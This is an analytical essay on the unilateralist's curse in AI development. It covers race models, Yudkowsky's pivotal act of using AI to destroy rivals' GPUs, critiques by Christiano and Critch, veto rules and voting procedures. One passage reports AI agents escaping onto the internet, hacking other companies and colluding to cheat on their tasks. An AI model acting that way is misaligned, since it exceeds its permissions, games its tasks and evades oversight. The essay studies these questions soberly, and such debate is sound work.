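
### When a rival may move first

In a race, the chance to act closes because somebody else acts, rather than by itself as in the two-period model. According to *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, the threat of a competitor's arrival gives a firm reason to invest earlier, whether that arrival is predictable or random, but assuming either kind of arrival doesn't explain why competitors move when they do. Tan's December 2025 paper on preemption also models the rival's incentives.

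Tan considers two players, with the United States and China in mind, who can each deploy a very powerful AI at a cost of I. With probability π the AI is safe. The player who deployed it, the leader, then gains V, and in the simplest version the other player, the follower, gains nothing. If the AI is unsafe, it causes a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

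follower: −(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term is the same for the leader and the follower, so it cancels out when a player compares the two roles. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. For example, suppose V is 100, D is 150 and I is 10, with an even chance that the AI is safe. The leader expects to lose 35 and the follower 75. Each would rather lead, although both would do better if neither deployed. If D doubles to 300, the expected losses rise to 110 and 150, but the advantage of leading is still 40. Tan calls the range of cases in which players deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and shows that it widens as the possible catastrophe grows.

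In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence differs from the AI race because a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to hold back. A player who holds back in the AI race still suffers if the rival's system fails.

The pressure increases if each player trusts itself more than the other. Tan adds a "saviour premium" to the value of leading, equal to D multiplied by the difference between the player's own chance of building a safe AI and the rival's. If a player puts these chances at 60% and 50%, the premium is 15 when D is 150 and 30 when D is 300. So the people most worried about a catastrophe can have the strongest reason to hurry. This is a variant of the unilateralist's curse, though Tan presents it as a formal version. The extra urgency comes from believing that the step's value depends on who takes it, whereas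 the 2016 model assumes the value is the same whoever takes it.

The paper does not show that waiting is worthless in every race. It compares leading with following at the moment of deployment, so it assumes that a player who waits will lose to the other, which is equivalent to setting h to 1 in the two-period model. Tan leaves estimating the value of the option to wait to future research. Tan also discusses earlier work by the economist Helen Weeds, who found that rivals in a research race may both delay if the technology is uncertain enough. In a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan cites, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Their model covers the period before a race has started, while Tan's players are already racing.

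A player's beliefs about its rival therefore matter a great deal. Tan expects that if reliable monitoring showed that the rival was far from success, the leading player could weigh costs and benefits in the ordinary way. But if it showed that the rival was close, the player behind might rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. Tan thinks voluntary pauses would not change the incentives, and proposes sharing the prize and making developers post a large deposit that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate. In the example above, guaranteeing the follower about 47% of the prize would deter deployment until it was worthwhile for the two players together.

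### Yudkowsky's pivotal act

Yudkowsky goes further, arguing that the winner of the race must also use its AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. He debated this with the researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021, in conversations published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. He then set it out at length in *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly anything a human mind can.

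According to this argument, weaker and weaker actors will become able to build an AI system that could kill everyone, because the chips that train AI are everywhere and the methods keep improving. Yudkowsky writes that five other actors will have this ability two years after the leader does. If all the powerful actors hold back, they only delay the danger, unless hardware and software progress both stop worldwide. A careful developer can build a weak, harmless system, but that won't prevent a careless one from building a deadly system six months later. One of the first developers must therefore use its AI to stop all the others, which is called a pivotal act.

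The case for acting early starts from a problem very close to the unilateralist's curse. The forum post *the thing where it keeps being literally him doing this stuff* defends this case. It reasons that if many groups deploy AGI, at least one will destroy the world, so an early group must "find some fast way to prevent the proliferation of AGI". But this remedy is itself a drastic step that any leading developer could take on its own judgment, so protecting the world from later developers' mistakes would depend on the first developer not making one.

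Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is an AI that builds microscopic machines to melt all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He does not advocate this. In *AGI Ruin* he calls it a "mild overestimate" of the power a pivotal act requires, and says it would be needlessly difficult to do safely because the machines would have to operate all over the world. He uses the example to test alignment methods, which are meant to make an AI do what its developers intend. A method that couldn't safely control an AI able to melt the world's GPUs would be of little use for a real pivotal act. The example also let him discuss acts on this scale without recommending one. He considered all of them politically unacceptable. In 2021 he said he had a more manageable act in mind, but he did not name it.

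Ngo suggested aiming instead for AI that makes faster progress on alignment than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would need to be able to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, which would make it more dangerous than one that engineers microscopic machines. He argues in *AGI Ruin* that there are no weak pivotal acts, because any AI strong enough to stop every other project is also strong enough to be dangerous.

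Two of the premises depend heavily on a fast takeoff. A developer can stop everyone else only if its AI is far ahead of its rivals' and of anything governments have. This is plausible if AI improves enormously within weeks, but much less so if several projects advance together over years. Yudkowsky also thinks that weaker systems will reveal only some of the problems of stronger ones, and that developers must therefore succeed on their first attempt at a dangerous level of capability. A slow takeoff would give them more intermediate systems to learn from. The claim that the technology will spread to weaker actors doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, although a slower one would leave more time to respond by other means.

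In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) shares many of these fears. He thinks AI could go from having a large impact to transforming the world in years or even months, and that AI systems might seize power abruptly. But he calls the idea of a pivotal act "misguided". He expects that well before any AI could easily overpower humanity, other AI systems will speed up alignment research and help demonstrate the danger convincingly. These contributions could greatly reduce the risk even if none is decisive on its own.

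Christiano also points out that a company powerful enough to restrict everyone's computers could impose a new world order, so existing states would see it as a threat to their survival. He argues that a person would need extreme confidence about how governments will behave to prefer this route to ordinary politics. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* takes a position between the two. It refers to an "AI defense system" and does not specify its form, but agrees that the system would need an aligned AI capable enough to run it.

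Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that the first attempt at a dangerous level has to succeed, but they disagree about r, how much people can learn beforehand. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers, as a problem that would appear late. Christiano replied that researchers could study such deception in advance.

Some later evidence favours Christiano. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describe how AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet, hacked other companies and worked together to cheat on their tasks. These systems misbehaved seriously while people could still investigate and respond, so people did learn something by waiting. Yudkowsky doubts that the lessons will carry over to much stronger systems, and these incidents can't show whether he is right.

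MIRI now wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that building it with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction, and that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent this. In November 2025 MIRI's governance team published a model treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It would limit the amount of computation used in AI training, track chips to verify the limits, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that restraint could work only if both hardware and software stopped advancing, and the treaty is in effect an attempt to meet that condition.

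The treaty also fits MIRI's pessimism about alignment. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty says catastrophe is the most likely outcome if "anyone, anywhere" builds superhuman AI with present methods. If so, no developer can safely carry out a pivotal act that depends on such an AI, and there is no point in being first. In Tan's numerical example of the race, leading is no longer better than following once the chance of a safe AI falls below 10%.

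MIRI still thinks time is short. Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. However, they warn that advances in AI could weaken it, and admit that the political will doesn't yet exist. Abecassis compares the plan to a defensive military coalition, in which former enemies unite against an urgent common threat. A country outside such a coalition might well see its demands as drastic.

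### Whether a closing chance can excuse anything

The main objection to acting early is that people can justify almost anything by believing that their chance is closing. If averting the danger would do a thousand times as much good as a false alarm would do harm, and the closing rate is 10%, then by the formula it is better to act now whenever the danger is more than about 1% likely. Anyone who counts the survival of humanity as the gain can easily arrive at such a ratio. Other people can't readily check the estimates, and an actor who feels the matter is urgent has a reason not to let them try. Even afterwards, the actor can always claim that the step prevented a disaster.

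Defenders of early action can reply that waiting sometimes means losing the chance to act. An order to evacuate a coast is useless once the hurricane has arrived, so officials are right to give it while the storm might still turn away. A rule against acting on uncertain evidence under time pressure would forbid this too. But forecasters can use records of many past storms to estimate the danger and the time left. An unnecessary evacuation does limited and familiar harm, and the officials who order it have public authority to do so. An actor who expects a sudden AI takeoff has no past takeoffs to learn from, and may have no such authority.

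The formula is also easy to misuse, because G is the gain from one step, which may be far less than the value of everything at stake. Someone who fears extinction but thinks a step has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing it should set G at a thousandth of the value of preventing extinction. If the step could itself cause a catastrophe, G may be negative, and H may be as large as the danger the actor hoped to avert. This is a particular problem for a pivotal act that uses a powerful AI, since its supporters think nobody yet knows how to control one.

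An actor who believes that time is short can also try to keep the chance to act open for longer. If a conditional pause leads rivals to stop, or if an inspection agreement reassures them that nobody is about to deploy, everyone has longer to find out whether the danger is real. Such measures do less harm than an irreversible step if the alarm is false, so they are worth taking on weaker evidence. But they may fail, and they take time, which an actor who expects a takeoff within weeks believes it lacks.

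## The case against deference: inaction and single vetoes also do harm

Joint pauses and inspection agreements need the consent of several parties. If everyone must consent, one party that underestimates the value of a good step can block it, which is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. People who distrust deference think this happens at least as often as the curse, attracts less criticism, and is made worse by advice to hold back.

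### The veto problem

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the veto problem with a Norse myth. Hel, the goddess of the underworld, promised to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world, alive or dead, shed a tear for him. Everything did except a giantess called Þökk, so Baldr remained in the underworld.

Giving everyone a veto creates the unilateralist's curse "with merely the sign reversed". If one approval is enough, the outcome depends on the highest estimate of the step's value, and if everyone must approve, it depends on the lowest. In the earlier example, at least one of the five people wrongly favours a step worth −1 in 58% of cases. If all five had to agree, at least one would wrongly block a step worth +1 equally often.

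Their modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto any non-procedural resolution. In the early years, the Soviet Union used its veto to keep new members out. More recently, the United States has blocked criticism of Israel, and Russia and China have blocked resolutions on the war in Syria. Some of these vetoes no doubt served national interests, in which case they weren't mistakes about the common good. But governments usually defend their vetoes as serving the common good, as the United States did in 2011 when it said that a resolution condemning Israeli settlements would hinder peace talks.

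Vetoes can also arise in much smaller groups. *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* (Davis 2020) compares an author who publishes a post that others think is harmful with a panel of readers, any one of whom can suppress it. A reader who suppresses a post that the rest of the panel thinks is fine is acting alone, just as the author is.

The principle of conformity applies to blocking a step alone as well as to taking one alone, so it isn't a general recommendation to do nothing. Someone with a veto should imagine that everybody else has approved the step and ask whether it still looks bad. Under the assumptions that gave five potential actors a threshold of 1.13, five people with vetoes should each block a step only if they estimate its value below −1.13. They would then wrongly block the step worth +1 in 8% of cases instead of 58%, but would wrongly let through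 the step worth −1 in about 5% of cases.

### How many approvals to require

A group can also require some number of approvals between one and all. Suppose that n people judge a step independently, that each approves it with probability p, and that it goes ahead if at least k of them approve. The chance that it goes ahead is

Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n. The formula adds up the chances of getting exactly k approvals, exactly k + 1, and so on up to n. For five people who each judge correctly 84% of the time, it gives these results.

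| Approvals required | Chance that a bad step goes ahead | Chance that a good step goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 99.99% |
| 2 | 18% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 3% | 97% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 82% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 42% |

Each extra approval required blocks some bad steps and some good ones. Raising the requirement from one approval to three blocks nearly all the bad steps and few of the good ones. Raising it from three to five blocks the few remaining bad steps, but also more than half of the good ones.

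Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied this trade-off in organisations. In what they call a polyarchy, a project goes ahead as soon as any one unit approves it, and in a hierarchy every level has to approve it. With the same people, a polyarchy accepts more projects of both kinds and a hierarchy accepts fewer. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees that can require any number of approvals, and worked out which number is best. The answer depends on how reliable the members are and on the ratio

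β = (1 − α)H / (αG),

where α is the share of proposals that are good, G is the gain from a good one and H is the loss from a bad one. If β is 1 and members are as likely to reject a good proposal as to approve a bad one, a simple majority is best.

For the five people in the table, their formula favours a majority when β is between about 0.19 and 5.3, four approvals when it is between 5.3 and about 149, and unanimity when it is higher. If good and bad proposals are equally common, the group should therefore require unanimity only if a bad step would do at least about 150 times as much harm as a good step would do good. It should let any one member go ahead alone only if the good would outweigh the harm by at least 150 to 1.

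Publishing the recipe for a pandemic virus might meet the condition for requiring unanimity. With AI, people who fear extinction can conclude that either continuing or halting development meets it. Those who think continuing could kill everyone will want every developer to agree before anyone continues, while those who think halting would hand control to a reckless rival will want the same agreement before anyone halts.

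Larger groups should require more approvals, but the number should rise more slowly than the membership. When the two kinds of error are equally likely, Sah and Stiglitz find that a committee should add about one required approval for every two new members. Unanimity requires one more for each new member, so it becomes stricter as the group grows. A group of twenty members who are each right 84% of the time would approve only 3% of good steps under unanimity.

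The calculation assumes that members want the same thing and vote as they would if deciding alone. Game theorists who study unanimous juries question the second assumption, because jurors may vote differently when they know that one vote can block a verdict.

### Whether people already defer too much

Even if the curse is real, people might still act alone too rarely because other pressures hold them back. David Hornbein argued in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* that these pressures are much stronger than the curse. People conform by reflex and stay loyal to their friends. Dissenters risk losing funding and promotion, and some have been imprisoned or killed. Most of all, it is hard to find better ways of doing things. Hornbein accepts that sharing weapons technology requires particular caution, but thinks the dangers there are already widely understood and that well-meaning people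 acting alone add little to them. He wants people who oppose an action to identify the specific harm it would do.

Several readers replied that technology can now do irreversible damage to the whole world, so the past is a poor guide. Another reader answered that people in every age could have said the same.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks and dissidents began much of what people now recognise as progress, often despite their contemporaries' hostility, and that it isn't clear the world would have been better off if everyone had followed the principle of conformity. Their main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most others with access to the papers presumably thought a leak would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had deferred to an imagined vote among them, he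 would have kept quiet.

One of their replies is that people may remember acting alone as mostly beneficial because the successes were spectacular, even if failures were more common. This is plausible, but nobody has compiled a full record of people who defied their colleagues, so it is a stronger reason to doubt the history than to conform.

Another reply is that the imagined vote could include people who couldn't have leaked the papers, many of whom might have voted for the leak. But these outsiders hadn't read the papers, so Ellsberg would have had to guess how they would vote if they had. Would-be leakers who are free to choose the voters can usually find a group that agrees with them. The wider vote constrains them only if they decide who votes before guessing the result.

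Bostrom and colleagues also argue that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting excessive respect for authority. They suggest that this respect has weakened in science since the Enlightenment because original ideas now win prizes. The principle of conformity could therefore be better advice today than it was in Galileo's time. It is unclear whether this applies to AI companies, which reward new ideas but whose employees may lose a great deal by speaking against their employer.

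One of Hornbein's readers pointed out that the Ellsberg case may not fit the model. Many of the officials who kept quiet had taken part in what the papers exposed, so their silence was weak evidence of whether a leak would serve the common good.

Hornbein's first example of a beneficial unilateralist is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre in September 1983. When the computers showed American missiles approaching, Petrov judged the warning false and told his superiors so. He was right, and he may have prevented a nuclear war. But he is an odd example to use against caution, because he stopped an alarm from going further up a hierarchy. His case supports independent judgment, and even a single person's power to block, but it doesn't support acting early on an uncertain threat. Whether it counts as action or inaction depends on what one takes as the default,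 since an officer who followed procedure would have passed the warning on.

More recently, MacAskill (2022), a founder of effective altruism, wrote in *EA and the current funding situation* that members of the movement, which tries to use money and careers to do as much good as possible, were generally too cautious. The harmful projects he had heard about mostly came from people who were seeking power or didn't care what others thought. In his account, people who worried about the unilateralist's curse asked for advice and changed course when criticized. If he is right, warnings about the curse mainly restrain people who are already careful.

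This is one person's impression of a small community, and later events weakened the essay's evidence for ambition. MacAskill relied heavily on the fortune that Sam Bankman-Fried had made from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and intended to give away. MacAskill warned that FTX might crash. It collapsed six months later, and a jury then convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

### Omission bias

Psychologists have tested whether people excuse harmful inaction more readily than harmful action, a tendency called omission bias. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, gave people stories in which the motive and the harm stayed the same but the character either acted or failed to act. In one story, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing. He either recommends the dressing or says nothing while the opponent orders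 it. Participants often rated the silent player as less immoral, and those who did tended to believe that his silence hadn't caused the harm.

The original participants saw every version of a story, so the comparison might have prompted them to draw a distinction. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, showed each of 313 Americans only one version and still found the effect. Ratings of immorality differed by a little under half a standard deviation. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants said the character would regret staying silent more than acting.

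*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) pooled 21 samples from 13 articles and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77), and there were some signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. The effect was stronger when people judged morality and blame than when they made decisions.

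The evidence on whether omission bias affects decisions is mixed. Early studies suggested that parents refused vaccines because they would rather risk a death from disease than one from a side effect. Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, found no convincing evidence that a general omission bias played an important part. When they asked people to explain their choices, few mentioned action or inaction. A laboratory experiment on generosity, *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?*, also found no omission effect in people's choices.

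People may choose inaction when they expect others to judge them. In an experiment by DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban, one player divided money with another and could take a selfish option by doing nothing, although an active choice would have left both better off. Players were more likely to do nothing when a third person could punish them. *The omission strategy* argues that researchers should study people's own choices separately from their judgments of others, because the two may have different causes.

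These findings suggest that the main problem is blame. MacAskill similarly observes that people criticise organisations for their mistakes but rarely criticise anyone for failing to start one that should have existed. An AI employee who expects an inquiry after a disaster may feel safer having said nothing than having raised a false alarm. But none of this proves that people hold back too much overall, and in the experiments by Lewis, Allen and colleagues, participants usually acted alone too often.

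### Which option is the default

To decide how many approvals a step needs, a group must know what will happen if the step isn't approved. In most examples of the curse, little changes: the recipe isn't published, or the rabbits aren't taken out of England. But when several companies are improving AI, the others continue if one holds back. Someone who expects a fast takeoff thinks the others' work may soon change the world permanently.

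The value of a drastic step depends on what would happen without it, which may be very different from today. Suppose a step would leave the world 2 units worse off than it is now, but without it the world would end up 3 units worse off. The step is worth +1. Two people who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether the step is harmful if one compares it with today and the other with the expected future. The comparison with the expected future is the right one, but it requires a forecast of what everyone else will do. That forecast adds another source of error, and larger errors make the curse worse.

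The choice of default can also reverse the effect of a voting rule. Suppose that five AI developers are considering a joint halt that would do good, and each independently judges correctly 84% of the time. If a halt needs everyone's consent, it happens 42% of the time. If continuing needs everyone's consent, so that any one developer can order a halt, it happens 99.99% of the time. But under the second rule, a harmful halt would also happen 58% of the time. Two people who both believe in deferring to the group can still disagree about what to do, because one thinks that developers need permission to continue and the other thinks that critics need permission to stop them.

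No rule currently settles whether AI developers should continue or halt by default. In practice, continuing is the default, because any one developer can carry on alone while a complete halt needs all of them. This doesn't show that continuing is safer, but halting isn't automatically safer either, since a partial halt may put the least careful developer in the lead. Each side should say what it expects to happen under its preferred default, and estimate the harm from wrongly continuing and from wrongly halting, rather than assume that the burden of proof falls on its opponents.

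When time is short, the way a group collects approvals also matters. Sah and Stiglitz point out that delay can reduce a project's value because competitors act in the meantime, as in a patent race. A committee whose members evaluate a proposal at the same time loses less value to delay than a hierarchy that passes it up one level at a time.

Suppose that a good step needs approval from all five people in the earlier example, and that the opportunity has a 10% chance of closing during each round of evaluation. The chance of approval in time is 38% if the five evaluate the step together, but only 25% if they take turns. Requiring only a simple majority, with everyone voting together, would raise it to 87%. Discussion adds further delay. If each member needs an hour to explain their view, a joint meeting takes five hours, but explaining it separately to every other member takes twenty hours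 in total.

### Withheld warnings, blocked halts and misread silence

An employee with evidence that an AI system is dangerous may keep it private because most colleagues wouldn't approve of making it public. The employee has usually misunderstood deference, because someone can let the group decide what to do and still insist that the group sees the evidence. A warning gives other people something to assess, and groups that share their information make better decisions than groups that only vote.

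A false warning does harm, especially if it sets off a panic or makes people ignore the next one, but others can check it. Davis suggests that an online forum where readers can vote a post down already protects against this kind of error. A reader replied that for some disclosures, such as somebody's home address, the damage happens before anyone can vote. The same would be true of an AI warning that included a dangerous training method. An employee with such evidence could first take it to a regulator or an outside expert who can keep it secret.

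Refusing to join a halt does a different kind of harm. If a halt works only when every capable developer joins, any one of them can veto it by carrying on. If ten developers each judge correctly 84% of the time, all ten would agree to a good halt only 18% of the time. This figure assumes that no company refuses for selfish reasons, though some may.

Some vetoes are less effective. Another of Davis's readers noted that when a country vetoes a UN resolution, other countries can often act without the UN. Similarly, developers who favour a halt can stop even if one developer refuses, but they can't make that developer stop. Their halt may still slow the field or persuade a government to intervene, so the refusal makes it less effective but not always useless. Procedures that limit vetoes could help if the participants accept them beforehand.

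Groups can also go wrong by treating silence as agreement not to act. The correction for the curse counts other people's inaction as evidence against acting. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* shows that this is sound if the others would have acted whenever their own evidence was favourable.

That inference fails if people are silent for other reasons. Suppose that a step is as likely to be good as bad, that five people each judge correctly 84% of the time, and that one of them favours it while the other four have done nothing. If the four would certainly have acted had they favoured it, the chance that the step is good is less than 1%. If fear or loyalty meant that each would have acted only one time in five when in favour, the chance is 74%. If the four were all deferring to one another, their silence is not evidence either way, and the chance remains 84%.

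A fast takeoff would make silence harder to interpret, because people who haven't yet had time to consider a question are silent too. An actor should ask colleagues before counting them as opposed. If that is impossible, the actor should at least consider whether they knew about the step, were able to take it, and would have felt free to do so.

### Whether a call to defer is itself a veto

Someone who tells everyone else to hold back is also making an individual judgment that affects the whole group. If the group stops whenever a member raises a serious objection, its most worried member decides whether it acts.

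MacAskill calls this the "bureaucrat's curse" and says he has seen something close to it. Nobody had a formal veto, but when one person objected strongly to a plan, it felt irresponsible to go ahead, even when the planners should have. Under this informal rule, consulting more people, which should improve a decision, makes the group more likely to block a good plan. If twenty people each judge correctly 84% of the time, at least one will wrongly object to a good plan 97% of the time. MacAskill proposes following the median view instead.

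Davis also suspects that people sometimes cite the curse to protect an interest group's power. An AI company would invite that suspicion if it told its staff to leave decisions about disclosure to a group, particularly one the company had chosen.

Defenders of deference can answer that a mistaken objection is usually easier to reverse than a mistaken act, since a group can revive a plan next year but can't take back a leak. This is a good answer when there is time. If the chance to act is about to pass, a delay may be as final as a refusal, and several short delays requested by different people can add up to a long one.

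A better answer is that a group need not treat a request to wait as a veto. It can treat the request as one estimate among several and ask for the evidence behind it. When Davis gave the example of a panel that can suppress posts, a reader suggested that the panel vote. The principle of conformity supports this, since under it a lone objector should give way in the same conditions as a lone actor. The objection therefore counts against groups that let any one person block an action, and against people who apply the principle only to those who want to act.

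In some cases a group should still let one person block a step. If a document might contain a recipe for killing millions of people, it may be right to give each of five reviewers a veto, because a wrong release would be much worse than a wrong refusal. But for warnings that a company's AI is unsafe, with no dangerous methods in them, the same rule would suppress 58% of those that should be released.

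## The case for deciding together, and whether it can be done in time

A majority makes fewer mistakes than either the most hopeful actor or the most worried objector, but assembling one takes time. People who favour deciding together think it is worth the time, partly because, they argue, a developer that prepares to act on everyone's behalf makes the race more dangerous even if it never acts. Critch made this argument in two essays in 2022.

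### What planning a pivotal act does to a company and its rivals

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch uses "force" broadly for the ways one developer might stop all its rivals. It covers hacking into their computers to destroy data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, generating media campaigns to get them legally shut down, and threatening them until they stop.

A company with such a plan must hire people who will tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world. Critch expects other institutions to notice this and stop cooperating. As the company grows, its staff know each other less well, and a new employee who voices ordinary doubts may seem likely to betray the plan. If the company does build a powerful system, its staff will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves. Its chief executive also worries that employees who would break into other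 companies for the greater good might walk out with a copy of the AI and use it against their employer, which would be the unilateralist's curse inside a single company.

Rivals are also likely to find out about a plan like this and respond, because people change jobs and talk. Competitors who hear of it will fear for their property and perhaps their physical safety, so they will hurry and take more risks. In the closing-rate model, one developer's plan raises the closing rate for all the others, which gives each of them a stronger reason to act early. Governments also have reason for alarm, because the plan involves breaking property law and crossing national borders.

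One reader objected that a company's attitude beforehand hardly matters, because a company with a well-aligned AI would ask the AI what to do and take its advice. But the objection assumes that the company has succeeded in aligning its AI, and most of the harm Critch describes comes before any such AI exists.

Critch also rejects the reasoning behind these plans, which is close to Yudkowsky's and which he says he has heard from dozens of people. He accepts that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe AGI, one of them will probably build a deadly one. But he doesn't think this means the first group should destroy the others' hardware, because people outside it can act too. Well before AGI, a company will probably develop AI with abilities that surprise people. It can show these abilities to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and those outsiders can help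 bring in regulation.

Some readers replied that supporters of pivotal acts understand this but are more pessimistic about persuading anyone. One of them wrote, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." If so, the disagreement is more about how quickly governments respond to evidence than about logic.

Critch thinks humanity should develop the power to destroy hardware for emergencies, such as an AI that has escaped onto the internet, preferably with devices that disable electronics without an explosion. But he objects to AI developers being the ones who plan to build it.

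### A change of course by many institutions

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch distinguishes the outcome a pivotal act aims for from the process of reaching it. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. If one institution imposed this on the world, it would be a pivotal act. If several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of it in their own territory, it would be a pivotal process. He thinks the process is safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once, and easier because it causes less alarm and doesn't require a staff who think like "villains".

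Yudkowsky replied that the example was too vague to assess. He asked how secure the internet would have to be, who would control the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. He wrote that he had talked about burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and that a proposal can sound milder just because it leaves out the details.

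Other readers tried to fill in some of those details. One, who had worked on secure hardware and software, thought people could build a monitoring network that would be hard to hack, with a person checking each alarm before anything fired. But nobody could define the behaviour that should set off an alarm. A detector sensitive enough to catch a rogue AI would also shut down harmless computers. Updating the detector frequently would give attackers new ways in. It was also unclear what the network should do about a suspected rogue AI in a country that had not joined.

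Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, welcomed the discussion of shared processes but opposed ruling out single acts in advance. He expected that a single, decisive act would be necessary. He argued that each extra step and participant gives a plan another way to fail and makes its flaws harder to spot. He also expected careful developers to be slower than careless ones already, and thought the delay from further procedure might make them too late or tempt them to skip safety work to catch up.

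Bensinger distinguished two meanings of "safer". A policy can be less likely to cause a disaster, or less likely to be followed by one. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US drug regulator blocked many tests for the virus. This prevented harm from faulty tests, but in Bensinger's view the shortage of tests did much more harm. He thinks a ban on pivotal acts could be safer in the first sense only.

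Critch mostly answers the demand for a sufficient plan in the essay itself. He admits that the immune system needs "a lot more details and improvements" and asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that it would work. He claims that a shared process is safer and more practical than a single act, but says he isn't arguing that humanity will manage such a process. This leaves Yudkowsky's question open, because a safer method is a weak alternative if it can't remove the danger.

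Another reader answered the objection more directly, arguing that people searching for one decisive act overlook small changes that add up, such as a programme with a good chance of persuading a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. This reader put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at perhaps 2–5%, and Bensinger gave the same range for pivotal processes. Neither had a detailed plan. Much of their disagreement came from how suddenly they expected AI to advance, since a programme that persuades a fifth of developers a year is little use in a takeoff that lasts a month.

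### Procedures for deciding, and how they fail

Critch doesn't say how the institutions would reach decisions. Several procedures could work for smaller groups. The earlier example of five people who each judge correctly 84% of the time illustrates how well these procedures might work.

The quickest method is to ask someone outside the group. Each actor names an adviser in advance and promises to take a drastic step only if that adviser agrees. If the five have different advisers, each as reliable as the actors and judging independently, the chance that someone takes the harmful step falls from 58% to 12%, while the good step still goes ahead 99.8% of the time. A consultation might take a day or two if the adviser is already cleared to see secret material. The method's weak point is the choice of adviser. If each actor could instead ask up to five people and stop at the first who agreed,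 the chance of the harmful step would rise from 12% to 38%. Advisers who share the actor's assumptions would also catch fewer mistakes.

A vote among those able to act requires a list of members, shared evidence and a promise to obey the result. An existing body could vote within days, but a new one might need months because its members would first have to find each other, agree on who belongs and protect any secrets. Rival companies might also need a government's permission, since competition law restricts agreements between them. A vote also depends heavily on everyone keeping the promise. If one of the five votes but will go ahead whatever the result, the chance of the harmful step rises from 3% to 17%.

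Actors can avoid most of the delay by agreeing on a trigger beforehand. For example, several companies might promise to stop training if any of their systems copies itself to outside computers, or a government might prepare an emergency shutdown and specify who can order it. The response could then take hours, even though the negotiation may take years. The companies need an event they can measure and someone they trust to confirm that it has happened. Triggers fail when the danger takes a form nobody foresaw, and a company that doesn't want to stop has an incentive to dispute the measurement.

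A veto that lapses after a set time gives an objector time to persuade the others, but not the power to block a step forever. For example, an objection might hold for two weeks and then expire unless a majority renews it. If the chance to act has a 10% risk of disappearing each month, one delay loses about 5% of good opportunities. If five members object one after another, the delays lose 22%, so the group should make all objections run at the same time. This procedure also favours action, because a step goes ahead if the objectors run out of time. That makes it a poor way to decide whether to publish the recipe for a dangerous virus, where finding the flaw in the case for release could easily take more than two weeks.

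Finally, an actor can take a smaller, reversible step first. An employee can show evidence to a regulator before giving it to the press, and a company can stop one training run before it gives up training altogether. The actor needs nobody's agreement, so it can start at once. How long this takes depends on how soon the actor learns something from the small step. It doesn't work for actions that have no smaller version, such as revealing a secret that fits in one sentence. It can also backfire if rivals see the small step as a sign that a larger one is coming and act first.

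### What a slow vote costs

The five-member vote cuts the chance of the harmful step from 58% to 3%. Suppose the vote takes three months to organise and the closing rate is 10% a month. The probability that the group can still act after that is 0.9³, or 73%, so the group loses 27% of the good steps it might have taken. The wait also makes some harmful steps impossible. The table combines these delays with the group's errors of judgment.

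| How the five decide | Harmful step goes ahead | Good step goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts at once on their own estimate | 58% | 99.99% |
| Each consults their own adviser for two days | 12% | 99% |
| Each uses the corrected threshold at once | 8% | 95% |
| Majority vote after one week | 3% | 95% |
| Majority vote after three months | 2% | 71% |

Even the three-month vote is better than letting everyone act on their own estimate, if good and harmful steps are equally common and equally large. It prevents a harmful step in 56% of cases and loses a good one in 29%. Acting at once would be better only if the good steps were about twice as valuable as the harmful ones were damaging. With equal stakes, the vote could take more than seven months before acting at once became the better choice.

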